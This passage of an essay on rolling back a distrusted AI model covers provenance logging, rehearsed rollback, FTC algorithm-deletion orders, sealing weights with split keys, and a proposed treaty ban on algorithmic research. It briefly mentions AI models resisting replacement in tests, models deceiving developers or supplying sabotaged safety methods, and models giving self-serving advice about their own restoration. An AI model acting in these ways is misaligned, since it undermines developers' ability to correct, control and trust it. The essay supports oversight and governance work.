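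A lab cannot delete a short method that people remember, but it can refrain from using it, and an inspector can look for it in the training code. How much the lab loses by giving up the method depends on how general it is. The lab loses almost nothing if the method helps only with the unwanted capability. If the method doubles the efficiency of all training, the lab will need twice as much computing power for every later model, so it will be under constant pressure to break its promise not to use the method.

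### Records a lab needs beforehand

A lab can delete a model's products only if it knows which ones they are. For each dataset, program and finding, it needs to record which model produced it, from what inputs, and what people later built from it. A model's name is too vague for this, because several checkpoints may share it. A better identifier is a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The authorship of code also needs careful recording, because if agents submit their work under the account of the person who started them, the version history will show that person as the author.

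Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists what to log when an agent tries out a new version of itself:

- hashes of the old and new versions
- when the trial started and ended, and how much work the new version handled
- test results and alerts
- the reason for any rollback, and any steps taken to repair damage

Records of which model wrote each example also help with faults that a word search can't find, such as dishonesty. With them, the lab can remove everything a distrusted model wrote without having to recognize the fault.

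It is hard to decide how much else to delete or seal. Suppose a fifth of a lab's files come from the withdrawn model, and someone builds a new program from five existing files picked at random. The chance that none of them comes from the model is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so about two-thirds of such programs contain some of its work. With ten files, the figure is 89 percent. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most new code, a rule covering everything the model contributed to, directly or indirectly, would soon apply to almost the whole codebase. A lab would have to choose a narrower rule, such as one that covers only the model's own output and anything trained on it.

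Detailed records also help anyone who wants to rebuild the capability, because they show which findings mattered and in what order. The lab can reduce this risk by sealing the descriptions and keeping the hashes and the links between files in ordinary storage. A hash can identify a file without revealing its contents.

### Rollback as a tested procedure

Lonkar treats the model as one of six parts of an agent. The others are its prompts and policies, its memory, its tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the rules that limit what it may do. An agent may have changed any of these, so Lonkar wants rollback to be a rehearsed procedure that covers them all, and describes what a team should have ready:

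- the complete earlier configuration, including the versions of all tools and outside interfaces
- a snapshot of the memory, or a way to reverse changes to it
- the settings that decide which requests go to which version
- the steps needed to bring the service back
- a named person with the authority to stop a trial

Some effects lie outside the agent. The lab can reverse a change the agent made to a customer's records, using what Lonkar calls a compensating action, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file the agent sent to a stranger. Lonkar advises developers to identify irreversible actions before they let an agent take them, and to control them more strictly.

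A rollback also can't make used test data unused again. Lonkar sets a fixed limit on the total chance of ever accepting a harmful change, however many changes an agent proposes. To stay below it, he allows decision j an error chance proportional to 1/j². These chances have a finite total because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Later decisions need more evidence because their allowed error chance is smaller. In his example, the first decision takes 84,564 test observations per performance measure, and the tenth takes 158,247. The numbering continues after a rollback because the risks the lab has already taken still count toward the total.

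The lab may later want some of the sealed tools or data back. It could treat each item as a new change that has to pass these tests, but then the grader must be reliable. Lonkar simulated a grader that overrated changes by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that used its scores without correction accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A second rule, which first measured the grader's bias on separate data, accepted no harmful changes. When the separate data greatly understated the bias, the second rule failed in all 3,000 campaigns. Lonkar has not tried the procedure on a real agent, so nobody knows how well it works in practice or whether a lab could do so much testing.

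### The FTC's deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy both improperly obtained data and what they built from it. The first such order, in 2019, concerned the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. It covered "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data, as quoted by Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews.

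The order against Everalbum in 2021 is a closer match for an AI lab. The company ran Ever, an app for storing photos, and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software, which it sold under the name Paravision. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines:

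| What Everalbum had to destroy | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) made without the user's express consent | 90 days |
| "Affected Work Product" | 90 days |

The last category means "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that the law required it to keep, such as evidence for a lawsuit, if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. The FTC can demand records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra welcomed the requirement that Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception," since earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook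 keep such technology. He regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty.

A later case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children run by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected children's data without properly notifying parents and getting their consent, and a court approved the settlement in March 2022. The companies had to destroy the data and any models or algorithms made even partly from it, again within 90 days and with a sworn statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the settlement also barred them from using or benefiting from children's data they had collected earlier. This term resembles the third option for a carrier, leaving it unused. That option is the hardest to police because a company can benefit from data without keeping any of it.

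Most of what is known about compliance comes from the companies. After an advocacy group asked, the FTC promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. In the 2022 compliance report, the company, now called Paravision, says it filed all the sworn statements on time. No similar report seems to be public for Kurbo.

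Paravision's report also suggests that the deletion did little to set the company back. Paravision said its face recognition still ranked among the best in the world, although it had trained the software it was selling on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images it had bought. It had the replacement ready before the order existed. According to a company statement in Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*, the first model without Ever data dates to September 2020, four months before the FTC announced its complaint. The company still had engineers who had built such a system before, and the order didn't cover what they had learned. Skill may not be the whole explanation, since public face datasets were plentiful.

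A regulator who wanted a rollback to last would therefore need a broader definition. "Models or algorithms" may not cover a written finding, a list of failed experiments, or a student model that learned from a deleted model's answers and never saw the original photos. The wording used for Cambridge Analytica comes closer because it includes "information." But a broad definition can go too far, as it would if it covered a lab's codebase. Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that destroying a model would often be out of proportion to the offense, for instance in the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI.

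The FTC may be moving away from this remedy. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures," according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. The same month, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, but it reported in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, after having almost twelve years to learn from both. It certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC, but according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), it made the statement about the models to a congresswoman's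 office.

### Destroying or sealing the later checkpoint

Whether to destroy the later checkpoint depends partly on what else the lab keeps. In the earlier example, a lab that kept all its findings needed only 44 days to regain the capability without the checkpoint, so destroying the file would delay it by that long, compared with almost three years for a lab that had lost all its findings.

If the lab keeps the checkpoint, researchers can find out how the fault arose and check whether a new test for deception would have caught it. If the lab retrains the model, they can compare the two to see whether the fault has come back. Investigators may need the weights as evidence, and the developer may have promised to keep them. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company exists. One reason was that some Claude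 models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Another was that the models might have interests of their own.

A lab that keeps the checkpoint can encrypt it and divide the key so that no single person can open it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To require three of five keyholders, the lab hides the key s in a curve,

f(x) = s + a·x + b·x²,

where a and b are random numbers, and gives each holder one point on the curve. (In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.) Three points determine the curve and therefore s, while two points reveal nothing about it. If each holder had a 20 percent chance of giving in to pressure to open the seal, independently of the others, the chance that at least three would give in is about 6 percent. But commercial pressure would affect everyone in the company at once. Some of the holders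 should therefore be outsiders with no stake in its success, such as a regulator.

Unsealing the weights creates new risks. Researchers have to decrypt them to run the model, so they need machines without an internet connection and a way to confirm afterward that no decrypted copy remains. They also have to be wary of the model's advice, especially about whether to restore it.

Smallpox shows how a temporary seal can become permanent. The world eradicated the disease by 1980, and since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the virus. Member states of the World Health Organization have debated destroying these stocks for decades and have repeatedly put it off so that research could continue. Destroying the stocks has also become less useful. In 2018, researchers in Canada described how they had made a related virus, horsepox, from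 DNA ordered from a company.

An AI lab could avoid this by setting an end date when it seals the checkpoint. It could follow the example of the Everalbum order, which gives the company 30 days to destroy retained material once the legal reason for keeping it has ended. Sealing the checkpoint for about a year and then destroying it seems best for a lab that wants to give up a capability but doesn't yet understand what went wrong. A lab that only wants to correct a fault and plans to rebuild the capability anyway gains little by destroying the checkpoint.

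### Knowledge worth keeping

Some of what survives a rollback is useful for safety, such as the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found for training faults out of a small model. Keeping such findings may be the best reason to roll back instead of stopping. A lab that rolls back can continue with an earlier model it understands better and use the later one's safety findings to improve it, while a lab that stops has to choose between a model it distrusts and no model at all. OpenBrain rolls back in this way in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

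Safety findings can also improve capabilities. Safety researchers who wanted models to follow human intentions did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers supply the reward. The method also made ChatGPT far more useful than the raw language model it was built on. Tests pose the same problem, because a set of tasks that measures whether a model can do dangerous research can also train a model to do it.

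To decide which safety findings to keep, the lab could run a rehearsal like the one described in the last section, giving a finding to only one of the teams and seeing whether that team rebuilds the capability faster. If there is no difference, the finding is fairly safe to keep. Testing every finding this way is too expensive, so the lab would have to test only the most important ones. It also needs to check that the findings are sound, since a model that was working against its developers may have given them safety methods that don't work.

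### Limits on algorithmic research

One lab's deletions don't prevent another from making the same discoveries. A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, has proposed stopping such research by treaty. Under its draft agreement of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and track AI chips to enforce the ban. The coalition would also prohibit research that brings superhuman AI closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

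The agreement bans research because more efficient methods would let developers achieve more within the same training limit. If efficiency kept improving 2.8-fold a year, then after five years a training run at the limit would match one that used 2.8⁵ ≈ 172 times as much compute with the original methods. That is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly eight times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Progress would probably be slower under the agreement because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but a limit on training alone would still weaken every year.

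Enforcing a ban on research is much harder than counting chips. The draft would let people keep clusters equivalent to up to 16 H100 processors outside monitored facilities, and the NanoGPT speedrun needs only eight. Anyone could keep looking for better optimizers at that scale, though they couldn't legally test their ideas in a very large run. Suppressing a discovery is also difficult. In 1979, the American government won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

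The agreement could have an effect without stopping every hobbyist. Most large advances need well-funded teams, which are easier to find, and many researchers would change fields if their work became illegal. MIRI's group proposes several ways to verify the research ban, and believes the agreement would be sufficient if countries adopted it now. The group concedes that the political will doesn't exist, and that further progress in AI could make the agreement less effective.

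Another objection to the ban is that more efficient methods make AI cheaper for hospitals and schools as well as for labs that want to build something dangerous. The ban's boundary would also be hard to draw, because an optimizer like Muon is general mathematics. And officials who decide which research is too dangerous to allow could use that power for other purposes.

A ban might also let staff knowledge fade, which a rollback at one lab can't do. People who leave a lab usually go on practicing their skills elsewhere, but under a ban they would have to stop. Thompson estimated that shipyards lost about 5 percent of their experience a month. At that rate, roughly 5 percent of the staff's experience would remain after five years. Safety researchers who need the same skills to train and study large models would lose them just as quickly, unless the ban exempted their work.
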